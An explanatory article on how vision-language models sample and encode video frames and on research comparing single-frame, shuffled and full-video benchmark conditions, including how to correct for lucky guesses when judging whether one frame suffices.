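# Single-frame versus multi-frame input to vision-language models: what is lost when a video is reduced to one frame

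## What does a model receive when it is shown a video?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Many current VLMs accept video, and researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of clips with questions whose answers the testers already know. Researchers often run the benchmark again with only one frame of each clip. If accuracy drops from, say, 70% to 50%, they usually attribute the 20-point drop to the loss of temporal information, meaning information the model could get from the clip as it unfolds but not from a still. That interpretation depends on what the model originally received, which is much less than a person watching the clip would see.

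In a twelve-second kitchen clip, a cook takes butter from the fridge, drops it into a saucepan, adds salt, then pepper, and stirs with a wooden spoon. At 30 frames per second, the clip contains 360 frames. Even these leave out part of the event. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a video as a partial, lossy and ordered observation of the world. Here, for instance, the camera is level with the worktop, so it doesn't record the inside of the pan. A VLM receives only a small share of the 360 frames.

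### Frame sampling

Picking that share is called frame sampling, and there are two basic rules for it. Under a fixed count, the software cuts the video into equal segments and takes one frame from each. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for errors in video description, used this rule with closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. It took 128 frames per video, shrank each to at most 512 pixels on its longer side, and sent them as JPEG images. Under a fixed rate, the software takes a set number of frames per second. Google samples one frame per second by default for its Gemini models.

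In a long video, a fixed number of frames leaves wide gaps between them, and a fixed rate produces too many, so most developers combine the two. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, which introduces a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, take two frames per second up to a cap of 128 (384 for longer inputs), and space the frames evenly past the cap. They always keep the last frame, because most video players leave it on the screen at the end. Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025), in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, also take two frames per second, but never fewer than 4 or more than 96. Their rule yields 24 frames for the kitchen clip and 96 for an hour-long lecture, about one every 37 seconds. AWS's *Multimodal understanding*, a guide to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model, gives one frame per second for videos of up to 16 minutes and a constant 960 frames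 beyond that, although a table in the same guide lists 1,200 frames for a 20-minute video.

In the normal test condition, full-video input, the model gets many frames sampled from the clip, in order. Because of the recipes above, this input differs between models. The tests for *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset of specialised actions, used the sampling that each model's developer recommends, which is up to 48 evenly spaced frames for InternVL3.5, two per second for Qwen3-VL, and one per second for GPT and Gemini models. The kitchen clip would become up to 48 frames for InternVL3.5, 24 for Qwen3-VL, and 12 for GPT and Gemini models. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure*, let each model's own software sample one set of short clips, and the median clip came to 22 frames for Molmo2 and 10 for Qwen3-VL. Brkic and colleagues argue that scores developers obtained under such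 different rules are not directly comparable.

Twelve frames can also miss things any viewer would notice. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at one frame per second. If the cook's spoon circles the pan exactly once a second, it appears in the same spot in every sampled frame, so the full-video input shows it as still.

Some models do not accept video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and marks video "Not supported", so a tester has to extract frames and send them as images. OpenAI's *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities* (2025) demonstrates the same workaround for an older model.

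Sampling at fixed steps is still the default, but there are alternatives. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) describes a model that works from the compressed video stream, which changes which frames, and which parts of frames, reach it. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) presents a mode in which the model requests stretches of the video and sets the frame rate for each. This mode works well for long recordings but is poorly suited to tests that deliberately remove frames, because the tester has to know exactly which frames the model received, and Google allows custom frame rates and clip boundaries only in the older "static" mode.

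### From frames to tokens

A language model works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one, which the model represents as a long list of numbers. Pictures must be converted to the same form before the model can use them. In the usual design, described by Clark and colleagues, a vision encoder divides each frame into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A connector then merges neighbouring patches and converts the result into the language model's format. The language model receives these visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question.

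Models differ in how many patches they merge into one token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a connector that merges each 2×2 block of patches into one token. Molmo2 does the same for photographs but merges 3×3 blocks for video frames, to save tokens. Its language model therefore receives the same picture in finer detail as a photograph than as a video frame.

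Some models also merge consecutive frames. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in VLMs, lists one design that uses 256 tokens for each frame and another that uses 256 for each pair of frames. *TimeLens* (2025), a paper on locating events in video, explains that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder fuses every two consecutive frames at its first step. A single frame has no second frame to fuse with, so *TimeLens* duplicated each frame when it needed to be treated as a separate image.

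Frames are sampled because each one uses tokens. Gemini uses 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise. At one frame per second and the higher setting, the kitchen clip takes about 3,100 tokens, and an hour of video takes about 929,000 for the pictures alone. Google therefore gives one hour as the limit at high resolution for models with a context window, the most they can take in at once, of a million tokens.

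### Timestamps and position numbers

The frames themselves carry some information about time, since a cook who is at the fridge in one frame and at the stove in another has evidently moved. Rahman distinguishes two other channels that give a VLM information about time, neither of which consists of pictures.

One way to tell a model when each frame was sampled is to insert a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before the tokens of each frame or group of frames. Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL do this, as does the model in the Keye Team's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The Keye model processes every sampled frame as an independent still image and relies on the timestamp to place it in time. TimeLens also describes a shorter variant, a single sentence at the start of the prompt that lists all the sampling times.

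The other channel is position numbers. Attention, the core operation of a language model, lets each token use information from the others but by itself ignores their order, so developers attach a position to every token. The usual method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates a token's numbers by an angle that grows with its position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. Molmo2 numbers all tokens in one sequence, frame after frame. The Qwen models give each token three numbers, for time, height and width. All patches of a still image share the same time number, while patches from later video frames get higher ones.

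The Qwen models have changed what the time number counts more than once. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2-VL counted frames. *When Does Sharing Work* (2026), a paper on encoders for several kinds of media, points out that a frame count mixes up position in time with sampling rate. The moment when the salt goes in, four seconds into the kitchen clip, is frame 4 at one frame per second and frame 16 at four frames per second. Qwen2.5-VL tied the numbers to real time instead, and the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) sets one step at 80 milliseconds, which puts the salt 50 steps in at any sampling rate. Qwen3-VL dropped the link to real time because its developers found that the numbers became very large and sparse in long videos, and that the model needed training clips at many frame rates to learn the scheme. They kept the three position numbers and moved the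 clock time into written timestamps.

### What disappears with the other frames

If a tester keeps only the frame from the tenth second of the kitchen clip, the model receives an image of the cook standing at the stove with the spoon in the pan and the fridge shut. Testers may instead keep the first, middle or last frame, or a random one, and the choice matters.

A model given one frame of a cooking video is asked, *What does the cook take from the fridge: butter, milk, eggs or cheese?* The answer was visible about nine seconds before that frame but is not visible in it. This is a loss of coverage, where coverage is how much of what happens in the clip is visible in the supplied frames, regardless of their order. The question can be answered without seeing motion, so a single frame would have been enough if it had been the right one.

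Motion blur aside, no single frame can show whether a cook is stirring or holding the spoon still, because a spoon in a pan looks the same either way. Two frames with the spoon in different places would show that the cook is stirring, whichever frame came first.

A model given one clear frame of a cook adding salt and another of the cook adding pepper could still be unable to tell which went in first, because the answer depends only on the order of the frames. Other questions about order can be answered from a single frame. If the cook salted an egg that was already frying in plain view, one frame of the falling salt would show that the frying started first. Researchers call this a static shortcut, a way to reach the right answer from objects or scenery in one frame without following what happens.

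The salt-and-pepper question also shows that reducing a video to one frame can remove more than one kind of information. In the tenth second, the cook is holding neither the salt nor the pepper, so a model given only that frame lacks both coverage and order, and we can't tell from its wrong answer which of the two it needed.

### Scoring the answers

Most video question-answering benchmarks are multiple choice, so a program can mark the answers without judging their wording. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Since a model can be right by luck, accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance accuracy, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A score of 50% is twice chance on the fridge question but equal to chance on the other two kitchen questions, which have two options each. When a benchmark mixes the two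 kinds, chance accuracy is the average over its questions, about 42% for these three.

Rahman uses two benchmarks of temporal understanding, TempCompass and TVBench. TempCompass has 1,580 questions with two to four options each, so chance accuracy differs between categories. TVBench has 2,205 questions in nine categories, and chance accuracy is 31.5% when every category counts equally. A model may also beat chance without any picture, because the right option tends to be the most plausible one or because the wording of the options reveals it.

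### The four test conditions

Testers run a benchmark under up to four conditions. The question and the answer options stay the same throughout, and only the pictures change.

| Condition | What the model gets besides the question | Kitchen questions the pictures can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only input | No picture at all | None |
| Single-frame input | One frame of the clip | The fridge, if it is the right frame |
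| Shuffled input | The frames of the full-video input, in random order | The fridge and the stirring |
| Full-video input | Many sampled frames, in order | All three, if the sampling has caught them |

Testers run models on shuffled frames, a single frame or no frames because a full-video score alone cannot show how a model reached its answers. If accuracy barely changes in one of these conditions, the missing information contributed little to the full-video score. The multi-frame gain is full-video accuracy minus single-frame accuracy, and the order gain is full-video accuracy minus shuffled-frame accuracy.

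Timestamps and position numbers make the conditions less clean in practice than in the table. Rahman's text-only run sends blank frames but keeps the timestamps. He also keeps the timestamp in his single-frame run, reasoning that a lone frame without one is unlike anything some models saw in training. When shuffling frames, a tester can either leave the timestamps in their original order, so that the first picture shown has the earliest time, or move each timestamp with its frame. Rahman runs both versions. If the timestamps move with the frames, a model could in principle restore the original order from the text alone.

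## How did researchers find that one frame was often enough?

The single-frame test is older than VLMs. Researchers first ran it on action recognition, where a neural network receives a short clip and picks a label such as *playing cards* from a fixed list. Newer models have superseded every system described here up to 2022, so the old scores are more useful for judging the benchmarks and test methods than for judging current VLMs. The benchmark problem has persisted with newer models. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of a recent video model kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when their input was shuffled.

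### Sports clips and reversed clips

*Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Karpathy, Toderici and colleagues, 2014) compared several networks trained on Sports-1M, a set of a million YouTube videos covering 487 sports. One network processed single frames, while the others processed short runs of frames and could in principle pick up motion. The single-frame network's top label was right for 59.3% of the 200,000 test videos, against 60.9% for the best multi-frame network. A network that merged ten frames in its first layer scored 57.7%.

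The single-frame network couldn't detect motion, but it received more than one frame of each video. To label a video, the team ran the network on 20 short clips sampled from it and averaged the results, which covered the video fairly well. The two networks' scores were just as close on single clips, at 41.1% and 41.9%. Either the labels rarely depended on motion or the motion-aware networks used it poorly, and these scores don't show which.

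In *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017) tested whether the order of frames mattered to I3D, a network whose filters extend across time as well as across the picture. They trained it on clips in normal order, then tested it on both normal and reversed clips. They used two datasets, Kinetics and Something-Something. Kinetics has ten-second YouTube clips of 400 activities. Something-Something has clips of two to six seconds in which people do simple things with everyday objects, and its 174 labels include pairs such as "Pushing something from left to right" and "Pushing something from right to left".

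I3D scored 71.1% on Kinetics whether the videos played forwards or backwards. On Something-Something, its score fell from 45.8% forwards to 15.2% backwards. A version of the network without filters across time scored about the same in both directions on both datasets. I3D could therefore learn the direction of time when the labels depended on it, and Kinetics labels mostly didn't.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. When a clip of a cup being pushed to the right is reversed, the cup moves left, so a network that tracks the motion correctly is marked wrong. The 15.2% result therefore shows that I3D used direction, but not how much direction added to its accuracy. On Kinetics, I3D beat the version without time filters by about four points, so combining frames can help even when their direction is irrelevant.

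Later networks were also sensitive to frame order on Something-Something. The accuracy of the network in *V4D* (2020) fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the frames inside each short segment were reversed, and to 20.1% when the order of the segments was reversed. *Interpreting video features* (2020) found that reversal badly hurt two quite different networks on Something-Something, while both still did well on reversed videos from KTH, another action dataset.

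Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, came closer to separating coverage from order. Their network uses eight frames per clip and compares pairs, triples and larger groups of them in order. They compared it with a network that averages the features of eight frames, which has the same coverage but ignores order. On Kinetics the two scored almost the same, 63.2% and 63.3%. On Something-Something the ordered network scored 34.4% and the averaging one 19.5%, while a network trained on one random frame per video scored 11.4%. By that count, about a third of the 23-point gain over one frame came from coverage and the rest from order.

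On Jester, a set of hand gestures, coverage by contrast contributed more than order. One frame gave 63.6%, eight averaged frames 85.4% and eight ordered frames 95.3%, so coverage accounted for over two thirds of the gain. The split is rough because the ordered network also has extra layers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the source of the clips explains the difference between datasets. YouTube clips tend to start and stop in the middle of an activity, whereas crowd workers filmed the Something-Something and Jester clips as single actions with a clear beginning and end.

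### Removing motion without breaking the network

Testing a network on one frame when it has only trained on clips can overstate the importance of motion. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *What Makes a Video a Video* with C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at a time. When they copied one frame 16 times, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101, a set of YouTube clips of 101 actions, and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. The loss of motion may not explain all 25 points on UCF101, because a motionless clip is also unlike anything in C3D's training data, and the one frame they kept may have been a poor one.

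To make the input look normal, the researchers trained a second network, the generator, to turn one still into a 16-frame clip. The generated clip had to produce activity inside C3D similar to that produced by the real clip, but it did not have to match the real clip pixel by pixel. The generator never received the action labels. To avoid poor frames, the researchers ran each candidate frame through the generator and C3D and kept the one that gave the most confident prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

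With both corrections, the gap shrank from 25 points to 6 on UCF101 and from about 15 to 5 on Kinetics. The generator alone cut the UCF101 gap to 9 points. In around 40% of UCF101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes, one frame came within a point of the full clip. These classes included walking a dog, while push-ups and juggling still needed real motion.

These 6 and 5 points are an upper limit on how much C3D used the motion in the clips. A better network could gain more from motion, and Huang and colleagues concluded that C3D had not learned to use it for many classes. The generator also adds information of its own, because it has learned from other videos how people and objects usually move.

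The researchers also tried an "oracle" that knows the right label and picks any frame that C3D classifies correctly. On Kinetics, one frame chosen this way beat the full clip by 11 points. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the oracle can try many frames and needs only one to produce the right label. The researchers saw nothing special about the frames it chose.

In *Only Time Can Tell* (2019), Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues kept all of a clip's frames and shuffled them, reasoning that cutting the clip to one frame would remove information about appearance as well as time. They tested people instead of a network so that the result would not depend on one network's weaknesses. Shuffled video is unpleasant to watch, and viewers still perceive false motion between successive frames, so the team showed the frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, like a slide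 show. Viewers chose a label for each clip from 5 to 15 related options.

A class counted as temporal if viewers scored above 70% on ordered clips and more than 40 points lower on shuffled ones (60 points for Something-Something). After adding the classes that viewers often confused with these, the team had only 32 of Kinetics' 400 classes and 18 of Something-Something's 174. They include styles of skiing and dancing, where clothes and background barely differ. Even in Something-Something, which its makers designed around actions rather than objects, people could name many classes from shuffled frames.

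The team then scored networks by their temporal advantage, which is their accuracy on the 50 temporal classes minus their accuracy on 50 static ones. I3D had the highest ordinary accuracy, 51.5%, but its temporal advantage was just 3.6 points. A network using optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames, had 41.9% accuracy and an advantage of 9.5 points. Ordinary accuracy on these datasets had thus favoured networks that were good with still images. These results don't show that one frame is enough for the other classes, because the viewers saw all the frames in shuffled order, and recognising a class may well require frames from throughout the video even when their order doesn't matter.

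### The atemporal probe

By 2022, researchers were testing video models with questions and captions, and image models had become much better. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input, and the embeddings of an image and a matching caption are close together.

Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, used CLIP to estimate how far one well-chosen frame could go. Their atemporal probe (ATP) works in four steps:

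1. The probe samples a few frames from the video at random, up to 16 in the main test, and shuffles them.
2. CLIP's image encoder converts each frame into an embedding. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training never changes it, so each embedding holds only what CLIP can extract from that still.
3. A small selector network, with at most three layers, processes all the frame embeddings together with the embedding of the question. It has no position numbers and so no information about order. It gives every frame a score.
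4. The probe keeps the embedding of the top-scoring frame, unchanged, and discards the others. Its answer is the option whose text embedding best matches that frame.

Buch and colleagues train only the selector, using the benchmark's own questions and answers. A yes-or-no choice of frame can't be adjusted gradually, so they use a softened choice in training and a strict one in testing.

The selector makes this a stronger test than using a random or middle frame. Many frames are blurred or uninformative, so a wrong answer from a random frame may only mean that another frame was needed, as with the fridge question. Averaging the embeddings of all frames doesn't fix this, because the bad frames dilute the good ones. If a probe that can choose among frames still fails, that is better evidence that the question needs more than one.

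| Test | Chance | CLIP, random frame | ATP | Multi-frame model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC (choosing captions) | 20 | 84.8 | 93.2 | 92.1 (VideoCLIP) |
| How2QA (instructional videos) | 25 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 60.9 (HERO+) |
| NExT-QA, all questions | 20 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 50.4 (HGA with CLIP) |
| NExT-QA, causal | 20 | 43.8 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| NExT-QA, temporal | 20 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 52.1 |
| NExT-QA, descriptive | 20 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 59.3 |

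On How2QA, one selected frame beats the multi-frame model by 4 points, while a random frame trails it by almost 11. A tester who tried only the random frame could have wrongly attributed that gap to temporal understanding. Even counting questions, which seem to require keeping track over time, often needed only one frame that showed enough of the items.

The NExT-QA result was more surprising, because the dataset's creators wanted questions that require causal and temporal understanding. *Bridging VideoQA and Video-Guided Agentic Tasks via Generalized Keyframe Extraction* (2026) explains that causal questions ask for the reason or intention behind an action, temporal questions ask what happened before, during or after another event, and descriptive questions ask about places, objects and the main events. The one-frame probe beat the video model on causal questions. The answer to a question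 about why or how something happened can be visible in a single frame, for example a child sitting on a cycle. On temporal questions, the video model led by about 5 points.

The probe did less well at retrieval, where a model must find the video that fits a text. On MSR-VTT, it ranked the right video first for 27.8% of texts, against 30.9% for VideoCLIP. On DiDeMo, it beat ClipBERT, a multi-frame model, by 26.1% to 20.4%. But it lost to ClipBERT on ActivityNet, 17.7% to 21.3%, where one frame has to match a whole paragraph describing several events in a long video.

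ATP's scores leave room for doubt. Its selector compares all the sampled frames before it picks one, so the choice draws on more of the video than a single frame shows. The multi-frame models were also weak by later standards. On NExT-QA, both they and ATP got about half the questions wrong, which may mean that the multi-frame models failed to use the rest of the clip even where it would have helped.

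Buch and colleagues then ran several copies of the probe, ATP, on the NExT-QA questions and used the copies' confidence and agreement to pick out a hard subset. ATP scored 20.2% on this subset, which is chance, but that result is nearly circular because ATP's own difficulties defined the subset. The video model HGA had no part in the sorting and still scored 44.1%, down from 49.7% on the full set. Its lead over ATP was half a point on the full set and 24 points on the hard subset, so the easy questions had masked a real advantage. HGA had several frames, motion features and frame order, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A better image model than CLIP might also be able to answer some of the hard questions from a single frame.

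### Training on one frame per video

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) limited the model to one frame per video during training instead of testing. Their model, Singularity, has an image encoder, a text encoder and a third encoder that combines their outputs. They pre-trained it on 5.4 million or 17.3 million captioned images and videos, using one random frame from each video, and then trained it on each benchmark in the same way.

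The "single frame" in the paper's title refers to training. At test time, Singularity gets several frames, 12 for most benchmarks and 32 for the long ActivityNet videos. Earlier systems often scored each frame separately and averaged the scores, so one confident mistake could sway the result. Singularity also encodes each frame separately, but it passes all of them to the combining encoder at once, without information about their order. The extra frames therefore let the model see more of the video but not the sequence of events. The results below are for the larger pre-training set, and the retrieval score is the share of texts for which the right video ranked first.

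| Benchmark | Singularity, one training frame | Singularity-temporal, four training frames | Earlier multi-frame model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT retrieval | 41.5 | 42.7 | 42.0 (CLIP4Clip) |
| DiDeMo retrieval | 53.9 | 53.1 | 42.8 (CLIP4Clip) |
| ActivityNet retrieval | 47.1 | 48.9 | 40.5 (CLIP4Clip) |
| MSR-VTT question answering | 43.5 | 43.9 | 44.3 (All-in-one) |
| ActivityNet question answering | 43.1 | 44.1 | 41.4 (MERLOT) |

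CLIP4Clip used up to 64 training frames per video and a model pre-trained on far more data. Singularity-temporal is a fairer comparison because it is the one-frame model with added layers that process four frames in order. Those layers raised scores by at most 1.8 points, and on DiDeMo the one-frame version scored higher, though by less than the variation between training runs.

The gap between the two versions depended heavily on pre-training. Without any, the four-frame version led by 6.1 points on MSR-VTT retrieval, averaged over three measures of success. After pre-training on the 17.3 million images and videos, it led by about 1 point. The benchmark was the same in both cases, so the gain from using multiple frames depends on the model as well as the benchmark, and a small gain can't be attributed to the benchmark alone. Lei and colleagues suggest that training on single frames is noisy,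 and that good pre-training makes up for it.

To check that their method had limits, the researchers built two retrieval tasks from Something-Something. In the label task, the text names the objects, as in "Throwing keys in the air and catching it". In the template task, the word "something" replaces the objects, so recognising keys doesn't help. With the smaller pre-training set, Singularity, which never trained on two frames together, ranked the right video first for 36.4% of the label texts and 42.0% of the template texts. Singularity-temporal, the four-frame version, scored 44.1% and 77.0%. More pre-training data raised its label score by 3.3 points but its template score by only 0.6, which fits the idea that the template task depends mostly on motion. Still, Singularity's template score was far above chance, which is less than 1%.

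## Which frame should the model be shown, and in what form?

Studies up to 2022 differed in which frame they kept. Zhou and colleagues drew one at random, Huang and colleagues took the frame that gave the most confident prediction, and Buch and colleagues trained a small network to pick one. Tests of current VLMs mostly use the first, middle or last frame. Both the choice of frame and the form in which the model receives it affect which questions the model can answer.

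### First, middle and last frames

The first frame tends to show the starting state. In the kitchen clip, this is the cook at the fridge, which may be enough to tell what they took out. The middle frame usually shows a typical scene, such as the cook at the stove, so it suits questions about the general activity. The last frame shows the outcome.

Brkic and colleagues compared the first and middle frames as input to four small models on two benchmarks. Videos in Video-MME range from 11 seconds to an hour, and clips in MVBench average about 16 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

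| Model | Video-MME: first | Middle | Two per second | MVBench: first | Middle | Two per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.9 | 43.5 | 60.9 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 36.2 | 38.4 | 50.7 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 51.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 37.9 | 42.8 | 54.6 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 65.1 |
| Ovis2-2B | 40.8 | 42.1 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 65.8 |

The middle frame did better than the first frame in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.9 points. Three of the four differences on Video-MME are not much larger than the standard error of 1.7 points, but those on MVBench are well above its standard error of 0.8. For InternVL3 on Video-MME, the multi-frame gain is 16.7 points over the first frame and 11.8 over the middle one, with the same model and questions.

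The first frame can give away the answer to a question about order. If the question is whether the cook goes to the fridge or the stove first, a frame of the cook at the fridge settles it. Rahman points out this leak in the order questions of TempCompass, where his single-frame run used the first frame. On those questions, the multi-frame gain was 29 points for Molmo2 and 21 for Qwen3-VL, and the order gain was 33 and 30 respectively. The first frame alone therefore beat the whole shuffled clip by 4 points for Molmo2 and 9 for Qwen3-VL. The leak could explain this lead, though part of it may come from the shuffled clip, which can mislead a model by presenting a false sequence. Still, a tester who looked only at the multi-frame gain would underestimate how much these questions depend on the video.

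Rahman checked his results with the middle frame, which doesn't have this leak. He took the questions that a model got right from the full video but wrong from the first frame, then started with the middle frame alone and added more. Accuracy rose steadily on these questions as he added frames, but stayed flat on the rest.

The last frame has the opposite problem, since it can reveal who won, how many apples are left or where the ball came to rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenState-AI*, tested whether the last frame is enough for text-to-video retrieval, using 956 AI-generated clips of about five seconds. Each of their 195 descriptions involves a change, such as a hand adding an apple to the two on a shelf. Most descriptions also have two near-miss videos, a semantic one that changes the objects (the hand adds an orange to two oranges) and a temporal one that changes what happens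 (the hand takes an apple away).

With five evenly spaced frames, a retrieval system built on the 8B version of Qwen3-VL ranked the right video first for 58.1% of descriptions, averaged over four subsets. With only the last frame, this fell to 39.9%. LanguageBind, which compares embeddings as CLIP does, fell from 55.9% to 43.5%. The Qwen system lost more accuracy on temporal near misses than on semantic ones. The share of cases in which it preferred the right video to the semantic near miss fell from 92.4% to 85.7%. Against the temporal near miss, it fell from 77.0% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

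The last frame can show an outcome without showing that anything changed. Three apples on a shelf fit the description of a hand adding one, but they could also have been there all along. The size of the loss varied with the subject. On the Cartoon subset, the Qwen system got 15 of 24 descriptions right from the last frame, against 16 with five frames. On the Toy subset, it got 5 of 21 right from the last frame, against 14 with five. Li and colleagues conclude that the last frame is not sufficient, but add that this doesn't prove the models follow the sequence. The five frames also include the starting state, so a model could do well by comparing only the start with the end.

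Some benchmark designers write questions so that a particular frame won't reveal the answer. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIP-V, a benchmark of computer-generated clips whose final frames hide running totals. When the final frame would reveal an answer, the software substitutes another question, such as which shape appeared first. A last-frame test of GRIP-V is therefore strict, but an early frame showing only one shape would reveal the answer to the replacement question.

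"Single-frame" can also mean one frame per clip in a task with several clips. In *TempCloze* (2026), a model must choose the missing middle of a video from four candidates. The single-frame baseline replaces the beginning, the ending and every candidate with its midpoint frame, so the model still gets several images and could infer a sequence from them. Using first or last frames could give away the answer, because the edge of the correct candidate might match the edge of the neighbouring clip. *TempCloze* tested this with an image-similarity measure and found that matching edges picked the correct candidate only slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance.

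### Random frames and lucky frames

Showing the model a random frame estimates its accuracy on a typical frame. Suppose the butter is in view for only the first two of the kitchen clip's twelve seconds. A random frame shows it one time in six. If the model guesses among four options the rest of the time, its expected accuracy on the fridge question is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4, or about 38%. The first frame would give 100% and the last frame 25%. One random frame per question works well when accuracy is averaged over thousands of questions, but it is poor evidence about any single question. A tester who sorted questions by one random draw each would label the fridge question "needs the video" about five times in eight.

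Trying several frames of each clip, and counting the question as answerable from one frame if any of them leads to the right answer, greatly overstates how often one frame is enough. Each frame gives the model another chance to guess. With four options, a random guess is wrong with probability 0.75, and eight independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. A model that couldn't see the frames at all would therefore appear to have found a sufficient frame for about 90% of questions. With 16 frames the figure is 99%.

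A tester who knows how often the model succeeds by luck can correct for it. Let *A* be the share of questions the model answers correctly from at least one frame, and *L* the share it would answer correctly this way by luck alone. The share of questions that can be answered from one frame is then about (*A* − *L*) / (1 − *L*). If *L* is 90% and *A* is 95%, that share is only 50%.

The 90% figure assumes that the model's guesses are independent, which they usually aren't. If the model picks the same option whatever the frame, eight tries are no more likely to succeed than one, and *L* stays near 25%. It is safest to measure *L* by running the same eight-frame procedure on frames from unrelated videos. Blank frames won't work, because a model without randomness in its output would give the same answer all eight times.

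Another way is to choose the frame without using the right answer, as Buch and colleagues did with their learned selector. The model then has one attempt per question, and chance accuracy returns to 25%. But a selector can miss the useful frame, so its score may underestimate how well the model can do with one frame.

A tester can also check whether a frame succeeded by luck by asking the question three more times, with the options in a new order each time, and accepting the frame only if the model is right all four times. Independent guesses would pass for a given frame once in 256 tries, and for at least one of eight frames about 3% of the time. Requiring five of the eight frames to succeed reduces lucky passes to about the same rate, but it excludes the fridge question, because only one or two frames show the butter. Neither rule detects a model that picks the right option because of how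 it is worded, so the tester also needs a text-only run.

### Comparing the best frames with the worst

Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, avoid counting lucky successes alone by subtracting the score on bad frames from the score on good ones. They use sets of 32 frames, so theirs is a test of which frames the model gets rather than how many. It works as follows:

1. They extract ten frames per second and use SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, to score how well each frame matches the text of the question plus its correct answer.
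2. They select the 32 best-matching frames and the 32 worst-matching ones. To stop either set from bunching up in one moment, they take one frame from every second of the video before taking a second frame from any.
3. They ask eight VLMs, with 256 million to 8 billion parameters, the question with each set.
4. For each question, they subtract the number of models that were right with the worst frames from the number that were right with the best frames, and divide by eight.

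The resulting score, frame selection sensitivity, ranges from −1 to 1. Ok and Lee call a question "key" if its score exceeds 0.15. Each model whose answer changes between right and wrong shifts the score by 0.125, so the best frames must correct at least two more models than they cause to fail. A score below −0.15 means that the supposedly relevant frames made the models' answers worse.

A second score excludes questions that models can answer without the video. Ok and Lee give all eight models a plain grey image in place of the frames and class a question as trivial if at least half of them answer correctly. They call the remaining questions temporally sensitive if the choice of frames made a difference in either direction.

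| Benchmark | Key questions (%) | Trivial (%) | Temporally sensitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 5.6 | 33.4 | 5.5 |
| NExT-QA | 7.7 | 37.0 | 7.3 |
| EgoSchema | 18.8 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 21.3 | 36.6 | 19.5 |
| Video-MME | 29.7 | 31.3 | 25.6 |
| MLVU | 36.0 | 35.6 | 31.0 |

The first three benchmarks have videos of up to three minutes, and the others have longer ones. Much of the difference between the two groups follows from the method. An average MVBench clip lasts 16 seconds and has 160 extracted frames, so the best and worst sets of 32 each include two frames from every second and cover almost the same events. In the kitchen clip, both sets would include the salt and the pepper going in. The question of which went in first would probably be classed as insensitive to frame choice, although no single frame can answer it. Ok and Lee say that their measure misses things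 like order and duration, and they do not claim that it measures temporal reasoning.

The shares therefore don't measure the proportion of questions that need video. They are more informative for long videos, where the best and worst frames can come from different events. Ok and Lee also compared the scores with human ratings of how temporal the questions were, and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.39 between the absolute sensitivity score and those ratings.

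Ok and Lee also ran a best-of-many test. They slid a 32-frame window along each video, asked the question at up to 50 positions, and counted it as correct if any window gave the right answer. On Video-MME, this raised average accuracy from 46.4% with evenly spaced frames to 73.9%. Eight independent guesses would give 90%, so the models must often have repeated the same wrong answer. Luck still seems to have contributed, because across the six benchmarks the test added an average of 15.3 points even on questions where the choice between best and worst frames had made little difference, compared with 23.7 points on key questions. Some of those 15.3 points may come from useful moments that SigLIP failed to find. They also warn that picking the best window may inflate the gap.

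### One picture or a frozen video

After choosing a frame, the tester can send it as a single image or as a video made of copies of that frame. Rahman used copies. The advantage is that the copies go through the same processing as the full clip and take up about as many tokens. But nothing moves in the resulting video, which may make the model more likely to answer that a cook is holding a spoon still rather than stirring. A single image provides no evidence either way. Copies can therefore push accuracy below chance on questions about motion and exaggerate the gain from using multiple frames.

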